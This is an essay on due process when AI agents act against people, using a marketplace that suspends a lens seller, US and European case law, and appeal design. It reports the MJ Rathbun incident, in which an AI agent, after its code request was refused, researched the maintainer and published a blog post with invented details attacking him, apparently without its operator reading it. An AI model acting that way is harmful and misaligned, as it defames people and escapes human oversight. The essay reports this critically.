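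Reviewers can stop paying attention too. In the example above, 5,080 sellers reply in a month, and 4,800 of them are fraudsters. A reviewer who rejected every reply unread would be right 94% of the time, so her record would look good even though the objection window did nothing. Reviewing the replies at ten minutes each takes about 850 hours a month. The €60,000 that the example allows for the procedure would pay for those hours at about €70 each, but if the company employed only half the staff needed, reviewers would soon spend five minutes on each reply. One safeguard is to make the reviewer write down which claim in the reply she checked and what she found.

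People may also object only to gain time. Each proposed action should get one hold, with a deadline for the decision. A repeated objection should extend the hold only if it contains a new fact that the reviewer can check. Fraudsters will then invent facts, but that is harder than resending the same objection.

AI makes it easy to write thousands of objections. If only the people who received a notice can object to an individual action, 10,000 proposed seller suspensions produce at most 10,000 objections. Comments on a draft policy have no such limit, so the operator should group them by argument and not count copies as votes.

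Fluent writing no longer shows that a seller put effort into an objection, so reviewers should give fluency no weight. They can instead ask for evidence they can check, such as the supplier's message about the faulty adapters. AI also helps honest people who write badly, a group the Court worried about in *Goldberg*. Rejecting objections because they sound like a chatbot would hurt these people most.

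### A notice for the lens seller

The marketplace could send the lens seller this notice, with a window of two days:

> We plan to suspend your shop on Thursday 12 March at 10:00, and you can object before then. We are worried about fraud because someone changed the bank account for your payouts on 4 March, someone logged in from Ghent for the first time on 6 March, and four buyers asked for refunds on lens adapters between 4 and 9 March. Please tell us whether you made the change and the login yourself, and what went wrong with the adapters. A few sentences are enough. You can reply in your account or phone us on the number shown there. If you have a message from your supplier, send it, but you can object without one. Nadia Peeters, who did not propose this suspension and can cancel it, will read your reply. If you reply in time, your shop will stay open until she decides, normally within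 one working day. If we don't hear from you, we will check the facts again and may suspend your shop, but you can still appeal afterwards. We have not told your buyers about this, and we are keeping the money from new orders until we decide. If you need that money for rent or other essentials, tell us and we will deal with that first. An AI agent prepared this notice, and you can see the records it used in your account. To check that the notice is genuine, log in as you normally do. We will never ask for your password.

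The timeline assumes that she is driving when it arrives.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:40 | The agent proposes five steps, and the harness queues them |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The notice goes to her account, her email address and the phone number she used before the change |
| Wednesday 10:00 | She hasn't opened it, so a member of staff calls her |
| Wednesday 16:30 | She explains the house move and forwards her supplier's message about the adapters; the hold now lasts until Nadia decides |
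| Thursday 09:30 | Nadia reads the reply, then the agent's file, and confirms that the new bank account is in the seller's name |
| Thursday 09:50 | She cancels all five steps, releases the money and tells the seller why |

If the seller had not answered the notice or the call, the harness would have rechecked the facts on Thursday at 10:00. If they still held, it would have hidden her listings and continued to withhold her payouts. It would have waited another week before cancelling orders, messaging buyers or sharing the fraud flag, and would have sent her a second notice saying so.

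## When an agent may act first

The lens seller's two-day window works only if the action can wait two days. If a thief has taken over her account and requests a payout at ten in the morning, the money may be gone by noon, and advance notice would only prompt him to act faster. An operator can offer four grounds for letting its agent act before anyone can object: urgent danger, a risk that a warning would defeat the action, a reliable finding that someone else has already made, and freedom of speech. Courts have accepted all four in some form, but usually to justify one particular step, while the agent that suspended the lens seller took five steps.

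### Urgent danger

In October 1906, Chicago food inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the meat had rotted. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food immediately. The warehouse company refused to hand over the poultry without a hearing. By its account, the inspectors then stopped its whole business, which usually stored about $2 million worth of goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out.

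In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that argued nothing was urgent because its poultry would keep for three months. Justice Rufus Peckham asked who would guard the barrels in the meantime, since guards cost money and might fail. He largely left it to legislators to decide when officials could destroy food before its owner could object.

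The owner could still get a hearing afterwards by suing the inspectors. They would then have to prove to a jury that the poultry was bad, because their finding at the warehouse didn't bind him. Peckham quoted a Massachusetts judgment about a horse that officials had killed because they thought it had glanders, a contagious disease. The judges in that case accepted that officials might have to kill an animal first, but not that a legislature could "throw the loss upon the owner without a hearing".

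Peckham did not really answer the company's argument that destroying the poultry would also destroy the owner's evidence that it was good. Operators can mostly avoid destroying evidence. A marketplace can lock a file or hide a listing at almost no cost, and nobody has to guard it afterward, so danger will usually justify locking or hiding something but not deleting it.

Danger in one part of a business doesn't justify action against all of it. Peckham let the city destroy the barrels, but he thought that stopping the company's entire business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Suppose the lens seller also sells battery chargers, and two buyers report that theirs caught fire. The agent should hide the charger listing and tell everyone who bought one to unplug it, without waiting for the seller's reply. Her lenses can stay on sale because they haven't hurt anyone.

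### When a warning would defeat the action

Margarita Fuentes bought a gas stove and a stereo from Firestone on instalments. More than a year later, when she had about $200 left to pay, she and the company disagreed about the servicing of the stove, and Firestone claimed that she had stopped paying. Firestone filled in the blanks on a form, and a court clerk signed and stamped it. This made it an order for a sheriff to seize the goods at once, although Fuentes had not yet received a summons.

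In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida and Pennsylvania laws that allowed goods to be seized without a prior hearing. A hearing would have revealed the buyer's dispute with Firestone about servicing, which Firestone had no reason to mention on the form it used to request the seizure. The Court left room for seizure without a prior hearing when a creditor could show an immediate danger that the debtor would destroy or hide the goods.

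Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a seizure without notice. The W. T. Grant Company said that Lawrence Mitchell owed it $574.17 for a refrigerator, a stove, a stereo and a washing machine. Under Louisiana law, the store would lose its claim on the goods if Mitchell transferred them to someone else, and the Court reasoned that notice might prompt a dishonest buyer to do so. The goods were also losing value with use while he wasn't paying for them.

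Louisiana required the store to do more than Firestone had done. Its credit manager swore to the facts of the debt, and a judge rather than a clerk approved the seizure. The store deposited a bond of $1,125, nearly twice the debt, to cover Mitchell's losses if the store was wrong. Mitchell could demand a hearing immediately, and the store then had to prove its grounds or lose the order. He could also get the seized goods back in the meantime by posting his own bond.

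*North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975) is the case closest to an agent freezing a seller's money. Di-Chem, a supplier, claimed that North Georgia Finishing owed it $51,279.17. Di-Chem's president swore in a single sentence that the company had "reason to apprehend the loss" of the money, and a clerk ordered the customer's bank to freeze the funds that same day. The law provided no early hearing, and the only clear way to lift the freeze was to post a bond, which North Georgia Finishing did three days later. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this law too. It rejected the argument that only consumers need such protection, reasoning that a frozen account can also do irreparable harm to a business.

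The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) arose from a fist fight. John DiGiovanni wanted to sue Brian Doehr for assault, and asked a judge to attach Doehr's house for $75,000. An attachment secures a possible future judgment, and in the meantime it makes a house hard to sell or borrow against. DiGiovanni supported his request with a sworn statement of five one-sentence paragraphs. Doehr learned of the attachment only after the judge had approved it.

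The Court assumed that Doehr could get a prompt hearing and still ruled for him. A later hearing might lift the attachment, but it could not undo the harm already done. Documents seldom show who started a fight, though they can often show whether somebody has missed a payment. Nobody had claimed that Doehr was about to sell his house or hide anything.

| Case | Specific sworn facts | Who checked | Deposit | Prompt hearing afterwards | The Court |
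|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fuentes* (1972) | No | Clerk | Yes | No | Rejected the procedure |
| *Mitchell* (1974) | Yes | Judge | Yes | Yes | Accepted it |
| *Di-Chem* (1975) | No | Clerk | Yes | No | Rejected it |
| *Doehr* (1991) | No | Judge | No | Assumed | Rejected it |

(The summary of *Di-Chem* in the *Doehr* opinion wrongly includes the lack of a bond among the law's faults. The *Di-Chem* opinion itself records a bond of double the debt.)

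Firestone and Di-Chem both lost despite posting a deposit, and only four of the nine justices in *Doehr* would have made one compulsory. In a separate opinion in *Di-Chem*, Justice Powell, who wrote *Mathews* the following year, argued that a hearing before a freeze would defeat its purpose. He would have accepted a freeze without a prior hearing if the creditor gave security and satisfied a neutral officer that the assets might otherwise disappear. The creditor would then have to justify the freeze promptly to a judge, and the debtor could free the assets by offering other security.

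These cases don't bind a marketplace that freezes money itself, but it can copy the safeguards:

- *Specific facts.* The agent records what it found, where, and why a warning would defeat this particular action. "Unusual activity" is no better than the sentence Di-Chem's president swore to. Since an agent has nothing to lose by being wrong under oath, a named employee should answer for the record.
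- *A neutral check.* A separate program with fixed rules can confirm within a second that the facts are in the company's records. A person outside the fraud team then looks at the case within hours.
- *A deposit.* The company commits itself in advance to repaying what a mistaken freeze costs the seller.
- *A prompt hearing.* She can answer the same day, and the company has to justify the freeze or lift it.

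It is harder to decide how much evidence of evasion to require. The Louisiana law applied if the debtor had the *power* to hide the goods, as nearly anyone in possession of them does. W. T. Grant's manager swore that the company had reason to expect the debtor to hide them, but the opinion gives no details. In *Doehr*, the Court looked for some sign that the owner was *about to* put the property out of reach. Operators should use this stricter standard. Every seller can withdraw her balance, so under the Louisiana standard the marketplace would never have to warn anyone before freezing money.

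The fear that a person will destroy evidence is an even weaker reason to act first. A marketplace can copy a seller's messages, listings and login records before it sends her the notice. Deleting the originals would then not destroy the evidence, so the marketplace can wait for her answer before suspending her.

### A finding somebody else has already made

On 26 August 1992 police arrested Richard Homar, a campus police officer at a Pennsylvania university, and he faced a felony drug charge. The university immediately suspended him without pay. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the university didn't have to give him a hearing first. A *Loudermill* hearing is meant to check whether there are reasonable grounds for the action, and the arrest and formal charge had already supplied them. Justice Antonin Scalia also rejected suspension with pay as the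 alternative, writing that the government need not give someone charged with a felony "a paid leave at taxpayer expense" (quoted in Education Week, 1997).

But the criminal charges against Homar were soon dismissed, on 1 September according to the UNC School of Government's chronology. The university didn't hear his side until 18 September, so he went without pay for 17 days because of a charge that no longer existed. The Court left a lower court to decide whether that hearing came soon enough. An operator that relies on somebody else's finding should check whether it still stands, and hear the person at once if it doesn't.

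The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dixon v. Love* (1977) rests on firmer findings. Illinois used its own records to suspend or revoke the licences of drivers with repeated traffic convictions, and gave the drivers a hearing only afterwards. The Court upheld the procedure because Love, a Chicago truck driver, could have had a full court hearing on each conviction, so the state mostly just had to count them. The state also had to schedule a hearing within 20 days of a request, and drivers who needed their licence for work could apply for a restricted permit.

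*Dixon* is the better model for an agent because Love could have contested every finding against him, whereas nobody had yet heard Homar's side. Few of the records an agent consults will meet that standard. A fraud flag from another marketplace is only that company's suspicion, or perhaps only its agent's, and refund requests are only complaints.

A court judgment that a seller had sold counterfeit lenses would qualify. But the agent still has to match the judgment to the right seller, which the court never considered. Unless one of the other grounds applies, the company should send the seller one short message asking whether the judgment is about her.

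### Publishing about people

In 2008 the *News of the World* published articles and secretly filmed video about the sex life of Max Mosley, then head of the body that governs Formula One. He won £60,000 in damages, which 5RB's *Pre-notification of privacy subjects unnecessary, Strasbourg court rules* describes as the highest award of its kind. Because damages couldn't make the footage private again, he argued that the United Kingdom should require the media to warn people before revealing private information about them.

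In *Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights refused to require newspapers to warn people before publishing stories about them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mosley loses privacy case in Strasbourg* (2011) reports that the judges still agreed that the newspaper had "flagrantly" violated Mosley's privacy. A duty to warn would need an exception for stories in the public interest. Editors couldn't be sure where the exception ended, so some would drop stories they were entitled to publish. The judges also doubted that the duty would work. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they thought that punitive fines could make newspapers comply but would also discourage political and investigative reporting.

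*Mosley* is a difficult case for the view that people should always be able to object before an irreversible loss. The judges left newspapers free to publish without giving him a chance to object first, even though his loss was about as irreversible as losses get. They had good reason to, since a required pause before publication gives powerful people a chance to stop true stories.

An incident in February 2026 tested the limits of this reasoning. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. He recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

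The agent then searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material about him. It wrote and published a blog post that attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice and presented invented details as fact. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it also replied to the closed request with a link to the post.

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". On his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His estimates are based partly on the operator's account, which nobody can verify.

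The judges in *Mosley* wanted to protect editors from being frightened out of publishing. Someone who uses an agent to draft criticism of a government minister deserves the same protection, and a law that made her warn the minister first would deter her too. But if the account Shambaugh thinks most likely is right, no person had decided to say anything about him, so holding the post until the operator had read it would not have suppressed anyone's opinion.

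A newspaper that publishes first can also be held responsible afterwards, because the person it wrote about knows whom to sue, as Mosley did. Shambaugh saw this on a small scale when the news site Ars Technica covered the incident with quotations from him that AI had made up. He writes on The Shamblog that the site admitted it and its reporter apologised, but that he could not trace the agent to anybody. The agent also apologised, but its attack stayed online. By then, Shambaugh estimated, about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

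A duty to warn seems even less likely to work for agents. People who run agents anonymously on their own computers would ignore it, so it would mainly bind operators whom an injured person can already find and sue.

*Mosley* covers only what the state must require of publishers, so it gives operators no reason to let agents publish posts that no human has read. Journalists commonly contact the people they write about, as 5RB's *Mosley v UK* notes, and operators can do the same. Before an agent publishes a post about a named person, a human should read it and normally ask that person to comment by a set time. Shambaugh could then have explained that the project had reserved the task to help beginners learn. He could not have vetoed the post, and the human editor could skip the request if a warning might let the subject suppress a story of public importance.

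### Does an agent's speed justify skipping the objection?

Whether an agent may act before a hearing should depend on what gets worse during the wait, and for whom. An operator might argue that hearings are outdated because they take hours and its agent finishes in seconds, but an agent's speed is little evidence that anyone needs it to act that quickly.

| Proposed action | What a day's wait could cost | Act first? |
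|---|---|---|
| Stop a suspicious payout | The money may leave for good | Yes, that payout |
| Hide a charger that catches fire | More buyers plug one in | Yes, that listing |
| Close the shop after stopping the payout | Further fraud, if the seller is a thief and can still get at the money | Usually not |
| Share a fraud flag with other services | Another service may deal with a thief | Only on strong evidence |
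| Publish a post about a named person | Usually nothing | No |

According to Shambaugh's reconstruction, the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. The code request was already closed, so waiting for someone to wake up and read the post first would not have affected it. The operator understandably preferred not to be asked, but this was convenient only for the operator.

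Waiting also disrupts an agent's work less than that of an inspector standing in a warehouse, because the agent can queue one suspension and carry on with a thousand other accounts. The fraudster may still cheat people in the meantime, and the comparison should include that harm but not the agent's idle time.

Some deadlines exist only because the operator set them. If the marketplace pays all its sellers at midnight and a suspicion about one arises at 11:50, the deadline doesn't create an emergency, because the company can leave that payout out of the batch. If refund requests have been arriving since 4 March, the company should ask about them that week, not ignore them until the 10th and then claim there is no time to ask.

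Other deadlines are real. A bank transfer may be impossible to recall, and a thief using an agent can request one within seconds of getting into an account. No human could hear the seller's objection in that time, so the agent has to act first.

### A rule for provisional action

When one of these grounds does apply, the agent should act provisionally:

1. *Take the smallest reversible step that deals with the problem.* Chicago's inspectors needed the barrels, not the warehouse.
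2. *Limit how long it lasts.* The step ends at a set time unless a named person extends it and records why.
3. *Tell the person at once.* Once the money can't move, a warning no longer helps a thief much.
4. *Hear her promptly.* The operator has to justify the step, as W. T. Grant had to, and it repays her loss if it can't.

Suppose the lens seller changes her bank details at 10:00, and at 10:10 someone requests a payout of €1,200 to the new account. The agent can't tell whether the request came from her or a thief, so it holds that payout for 24 hours and does nothing else. Her shop stays open, and the agent doesn't notify her buyers or any other service.

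At 10:11 the company writes to her account and to the email address and phone number she used before the change. It says what it has held, why and until when, and asks whether she made the request. It also offers to send the money to her old bank account immediately, which an honest seller may well accept and which wouldn't benefit a thief. If she replies, a reviewer decides within four hours. If she doesn't, the reviewer phones her before the day is over, and then either releases the money, sends it to the old account if that is still open, or extends the hold once.

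The small step also needs much less evidence. Let $g$ be the chance that the request comes from a thief, $A$ the money saved by acting before warning him, and $H$ the loss to an honest seller. Acting first is worthwhile, on average, if

$$g \times A > (1-g) \times H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g > \frac{H}{A+H}$$

Here $A$ is €1,200. If a day's delay costs an honest seller €20 on average, the company should hold the payout whenever the chance of theft is above about 1.6%. If it closes her shop instead and she waits 12 days for an appeal, she loses €1,800, so closing the shop to save the same €1,200 makes sense only when the chance of theft is above 60%. A payout request ten minutes after a change of bank account might mean theft 5% of the time, so the company should hold the payout but leave the shop open. (All of these figures are invented.)

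Nineteen of every twenty holds would then fall on honest sellers. That is tolerable only if each hold is short. Even a short hold can harm a seller whose rent is due that afternoon by more than the €20 average, so reviewers should again take urgent cases first.

Small steps can also add up to a large one. If the agent holds each of a seller's payouts for a day as it falls due, she is always waiting for money, and if a reviewer keeps renewing the hold on one payout, she may never get that payout. The company should therefore cap the combined total of all holds on a seller. If it still suspects her when the cap is reached, it can notify her that it proposes to suspend her shop and give her time to object.

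## Designing the appeal after the action

Some wrongful suspensions will go through whatever the company does beforehand, because the seller may miss the notice, the agent may have to act first, or the reviewer may get it wrong. Somebody then has to find out whether the suspension was a mistake and, if it was, put the seller back roughly where she would have been. A complaint form helps only if the person who reads it can see what the agent did and undo it.

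### One suspension, from notice to repayment

Suppose the marketplace's agent suspended the lens seller at 09:40 on Tuesday 10 March without anyone asking her anything first. A minute later, the company writes to her, giving its reasons and explaining how to appeal, as it would in an advance notice. It also has to list everything the agent has already done. She can see that her listings have gone, but she won't know to ask for the fraud flag in the shared record to be removed, or for the emails to her buyers to be corrected, unless the company tells her about them.

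The notice includes a case number and, under it, a separate number for each of the five steps. These numbers help the company if it has to reverse the suspension. If the fraud flag has a number, staff can find it nine days later, along with every service that has read it. Without one, they would have to search several systems for traces of the seller and might miss some. Separate numbers also let a reviewer uphold one step and reverse another.

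The seller appeals on Wednesday in three sentences and attaches her supplier's message about the adapters. A reviewer who had no part in the suspension opens the record the company saved when the agent acted.

| What the company saves | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The seller's data as the agent saw them | The refunds have since been settled, so the reviewer judges a different account |
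| The version of the fraud rule in force | The reviewer applies a newer rule, and can't tell whom else the old one caught |
| The agent's model, instructions and settings | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the mistake |
| Each tool call, with its time and result | The company reopens the shop and forgets the flag |
| The name of anyone who approved a step | An analyst ends up reviewing her own approval |

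Running the agent again can't replace these records, because a language model can give a different answer the second time and its developer may have withdrawn the version the company used. Asking the agent why it acted isn't reliable either, because it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what led to the suspension. The company should keep the records until the deadline for appealing has passed and any appeal is over. Only reviewers should be able to open them, because they contain personal data about people the company may have wrongly accused.

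The reviewer needs the power to reverse all five steps, including those that other departments run. She also needs a deadline. Suppose the company promises a decision within seven working days. If it misses that deadline, the seller's listings should return and her payouts should resume automatically, because otherwise the company would lose nothing by being slow. Some thieves would benefit from this, which gives the company a reason to employ enough reviewers. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly asks for an impartial second look with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

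The seller wins her appeal on Thursday 19 March. The company reopens her shop, tells the buyers that its suspicion was wrong, and sends a correction to every service that read the flag. It also has to repair damage she can't see. Nine days without sales may have pushed her listings down the search results. The suspension may remain in her history, where the agent would treat it as a warning sign next time. If the company trains its fraud model on past suspensions, her case will count as fraud in the training data until somebody relabels it.

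She has still lost nine days of income. A simple rule for compensation is

$$\text{payment} = (\text{days suspended} \times \text{average daily profit}) + \text{documented extra costs}$$

At €150 a day, with a €40 late fee on her rent, this comes to €1,390. This may overpay her slightly, since some buyers will have waited. But making her prove each lost sale could easily cost both sides more than the difference. She should still be able to claim more if she can show she lost more, for example because the suspension fell in her busiest week.

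### When several organisations hold the file

This appeal was comparatively easy because one company made the decision, carried it out and kept the records. An Italian case about a refused loan involved two companies, and the applicant at first complained about only one.

An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for a loan sold under its BancoPosta brand. Deutsche Bank, the lender, turned her down. She then found that Poste staff who handled loan applications could see her net income and existing financial commitments on a shared platform. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) reports that her complaint of January 2024 named only the bank. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had to ask whether she wanted to extend it to her employer.

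On 7 October 2026 the Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000. In their contracts, each company had called the other its *processor*, which handles data on another's behalf. The Garante found that both were *controllers*, which decide for themselves why and how to use data. According to a Garante note quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*, Poste collected applications and chose a suitable product, while the bank alone assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision. The companies should therefore have told applicants about each other's role. Poste cited "privacy fatigue" to defend its short privacy notice, but the Garante didn't accept that keeping the notice short justified leaving out who received the data.

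Kerry Thornhill discusses both decisions in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*. The bank says applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and never see the credit analysis. The bank can give Poste its reasons in a free-text field so that Poste can explain them. An applicant therefore deals with a company that didn't make the decision and holds only part of the file. Thornhill argues that if the notice names both companies, the applicant at least knows where to send a request.

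The case is a limited guide to AI agents. The Garante did not find that any decision was automated or assess whether the applicant received adequate reasons. She had objected to the use of her data and asked for its deletion, and both companies deleted it during the investigation. Someone who wants to contest the refusal itself should get a copy of the data before asking for its deletion, since deletion could remove the evidence of what the bank relied on.

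Agents could make this kind of confusion much more common. Suppose the marketplace's agent suspended the lens seller partly because a payment company's agent, relying on a third firm's identity check, had flagged her. The marketplace's reviewer can't withdraw the payment company's flag, and the payment company can truthfully say that it didn't suspend her. Each firm uses its own case numbers, and the identity firm may have deleted its log after thirty days.

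One flag can also trigger another that then seems to confirm it. The marketplace tells the payment company that it has suspended her, the payment company's agent raises her risk rating, and the marketplace's agent treats the new rating as independent confirmation. A reviewer would notice this only if each flag came with its source and date.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists denial of responsibility and delay among the ways institutions resist such challenges, and advises people to map the supply chain early. An individual seller can hardly do that for a chain of agents, so the organisation that acted against her should do it for her. It should accept the appeal, get the other firms' records within its own deadline, and drop any ground for its action that a supplier can't support. It should then send the correction to everyone who received the original accusation. The companies would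 need to agree in their contracts to these steps and to a shared case number before they let their agents exchange flags.

### What a person needs in order to argue

Even with a complete record, the seller may not know which facts would change the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the common kinds of explanation of a model's output are poor evidence of a mistake, although researchers have often hoped that such explanations would identify those facts.

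Like Huang and Grote, they contrast contestability with recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was right and changes her own situation. Someone who contests a decision maintains that it was wrong when made and looks for evidence to overturn it.

A decision can be wrong in two senses. Let $y$ be 1 if a seller is a fraudster and 0 if she is honest. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of fraud given the facts $x$ that the company considers, and let $\tau$ be the level above which it suspends. The company knows neither exactly. It uses a model's estimate $\hat p$ and the facts as recorded, $\tilde x$, so its actual decision is

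$$\hat d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision *normatively* contestable if $\hat d \neq y$, which here means that the company suspended an honest seller. They call it *epistemically* contestable if the true probability of fraud, given the true facts, falls on the other side of $\tau$. The lens seller's suspension may be contestable only normatively, because a new bank account, a login from a new city and a run of refunds may really make fraud likely, even though she is honest.

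It is hard to establish either kind of error with explanation methods. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change that would have altered the result, such as two refund requests instead of four. The seller may reasonably think that two requests shouldn't matter so much. But if the model is wrong to treat two such similar sellers differently, the mistake may be that it spared the one with two requests.

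Another method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single case to estimate how each feature affected the result. It might indicate that more good reviews raised her risk score. That would suggest that the model that scored her makes errors somewhere near her case, but its decision about her could still be correct. Anchors, which are simple conditions that almost guarantee the same result for similar cases, have a similar weakness. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when a person's intuition is right, a conflict with any of these explanations establishes only that the model has an error somewhere nearby, which is true of most models.

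They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- *Incorrect facts.* The login from Ghent belonged to a different account, and with that corrected the model would not have flagged her. To find this out, she needs to see the recorded facts and learn what the model does with the right ones.
- *Overruling evidence.* She adds something that the company never considered, such as the house move or the supplier's message.
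- *Disagreement between equally good models.* Developers could usually have trained many models that perform about as well as the one they chose. If three out of ten would have left her shop open, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because whichever answer is right, at least three models give the other one.

The 30% assumes that the recorded facts are correct. Agreement between the models would be weak evidence against the seller, since all ten would lack information about the house move. The lens seller has overruling evidence, which requires the least technology, only a way to send a document and someone to read it.

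Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people test how different facts would change the model's decision. They mostly assume that the person and the company both want an accurate decision, and leave adversarial settings for future work. A fraudster could use such tests to find out how many refunds he can claim without being caught. The marketplace could instead let a reviewer run the model on the corrected facts and tell the seller the result.

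They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this evidence. The right to express a view seems to cover additional facts, but reading the regulation to include a right to learn how other models would have decided is much bolder, since it mentions nothing of the kind.

### Should an AI system judge the appeal?

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) describes contestation as an argument over facts and norms that AI systems "can't (and shouldn't) referee themselves". In his example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. She might show that the bank has the wrong figures, or she might accept the figures and argue that a norm of fair lending should override the bank's limit.

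In his idealised process, she first learns of the decision and gets an explanation, then considers whether to challenge it. If she does, she presents her argument, and the AI system may respond with a justification. Somebody then resolves the dispute. If the system did this too, it would be judging a dispute in which it was one of the parties.

This is a good reason to keep AI away from disputes about norms. A person should be responsible for deciding whether the company should suspend people for a pattern that honest sellers often produce, because that depends on what the company owes them. The objection seems weaker for simple facts. A separate program can check within seconds, at any hour, whether the new bank account is in the seller's name, and it does the three-hundredth check of the day as thoroughly as the first. This matters a lot to a seller who is losing €150 a day.

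One compromise would let the program grant appeals but never refuse them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 120 innocent sellers and 1,080 fraudsters appeal in a month, and the program immediately clears 80 of the innocent ones. This spares each of them a 12-day wait and saves them €144,000 in total. Each fraudster it wrongly clears costs €2,400, if he trades for another 60 days at €40 a day. The compromise is therefore worthwhile as long as the program clears fewer than 60 of the 1,080 fraudsters, or one in eighteen. To keep wrongful clearances low, the program should grant an appeal only on facts it can confirm outside the seller's message.

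Human reviewers would decide the remaining appeals, and they may start to assume that anyone the program didn't clear is guilty. This would most hurt honest sellers with unusual stories. According to research Diakopoulos cites, an operator's reviewer needs access to the reasons behind a decision and the authority to act on them. In practice, a reviewer who only confirms what the program left in the queue has neither that access nor that authority.

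### Most people don't appeal

American health insurance has unusually good figures on how rarely people appeal. Likelier's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* cites an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. These insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19%, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials.

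Many patients probably had little reason to appeal, because a doctor's office can often correct a paperwork problem and resubmit the claim. Insurers attributed 25% of denials to administrative reasons and only 5% to a lack of medical necessity, according to KFF's breakdown in Becker's *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates*. The largest share, 36%, fell under an unlisted "other" reason.

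Even so, many mistakes could have gone uncorrected. Fewer than 850,000 denials were appealed, which left more than 84 million unchallenged. If just 1% of those were wrong, that would be more than 840,000 mistakes.

Appeal success rates vary a lot between programmes. On HealthCare.gov, insurers often upheld their original decisions on appeal, according to KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023*. In Medicare Advantage, which offers private plans to older and disabled Americans, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials of prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment), according to federal data for 2023. They won about 82% of these appeals at least in part. Doctors can often add missing records in such cases, which may explain some of the difference.

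KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests across three insurance markets, including Medicare Advantage. A patient who doesn't appeal a denial may go without the treatment altogether.

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it took advantage of how rarely patients appeal. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The estates alleged that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care on the basis of these estimates, although patients won more than 90% of appeals, because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February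 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. He did not rule on whether the program had caused wrongful refusals.

If the alleged figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which about 18 would succeed. This wouldn't mean that 90% of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, just as the 58.6% in *Mathews* wasn't the agency's error rate. But even if only 5% of them were wrong, the appeals would correct 18 mistakes and leave 499 uncorrected.

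### Helping people who never appeal

In the marketplace example, 120 of the 400 wrongly suspended sellers appealed and got their shops back after 12 days. The other 280 waited 60 days. The table uses invented assumptions to show how much several remedies might save innocent sellers each month, before subtracting the cost of running them.

| Remedy | Assumption | Saving for sellers | Main weakness |
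|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review | A review on day 5 finds a quarter of all errors | €609,000 | The reviewer sees only the company's file |
| Help with appealing | Twice as many wrongly suspended sellers appeal | €864,000 | Some sellers never respond |
| Collective appeal | Depends on the group and the complaint | Not estimated | Poorly suited to facts about one seller |
| Correcting similar cases | 100 sellers who didn't appeal return on day 15 because someone else won | €675,000 | The company must be able to find them |

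Automatic review requires nothing from the seller, so it reaches people who are ill, afraid or away. But someone who rereads the lens seller's file will find the same suspicious signs the agent found. Automatic review works better for mistakes that are visible in the records, such as a mix-up between two sellers with the same name. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews a month would take about 1,670 hours, so the company might start with the suspensions that have lasted longest.

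Someone else can help the seller supply the missing facts. A staff member might phone her, ask the two questions about her bank details and refunds, and then file the appeal for her. A sellers' association or an AI assistant could also help her write it, but an assistant that the marketplace provides should not pass her drafts to the fraud team.

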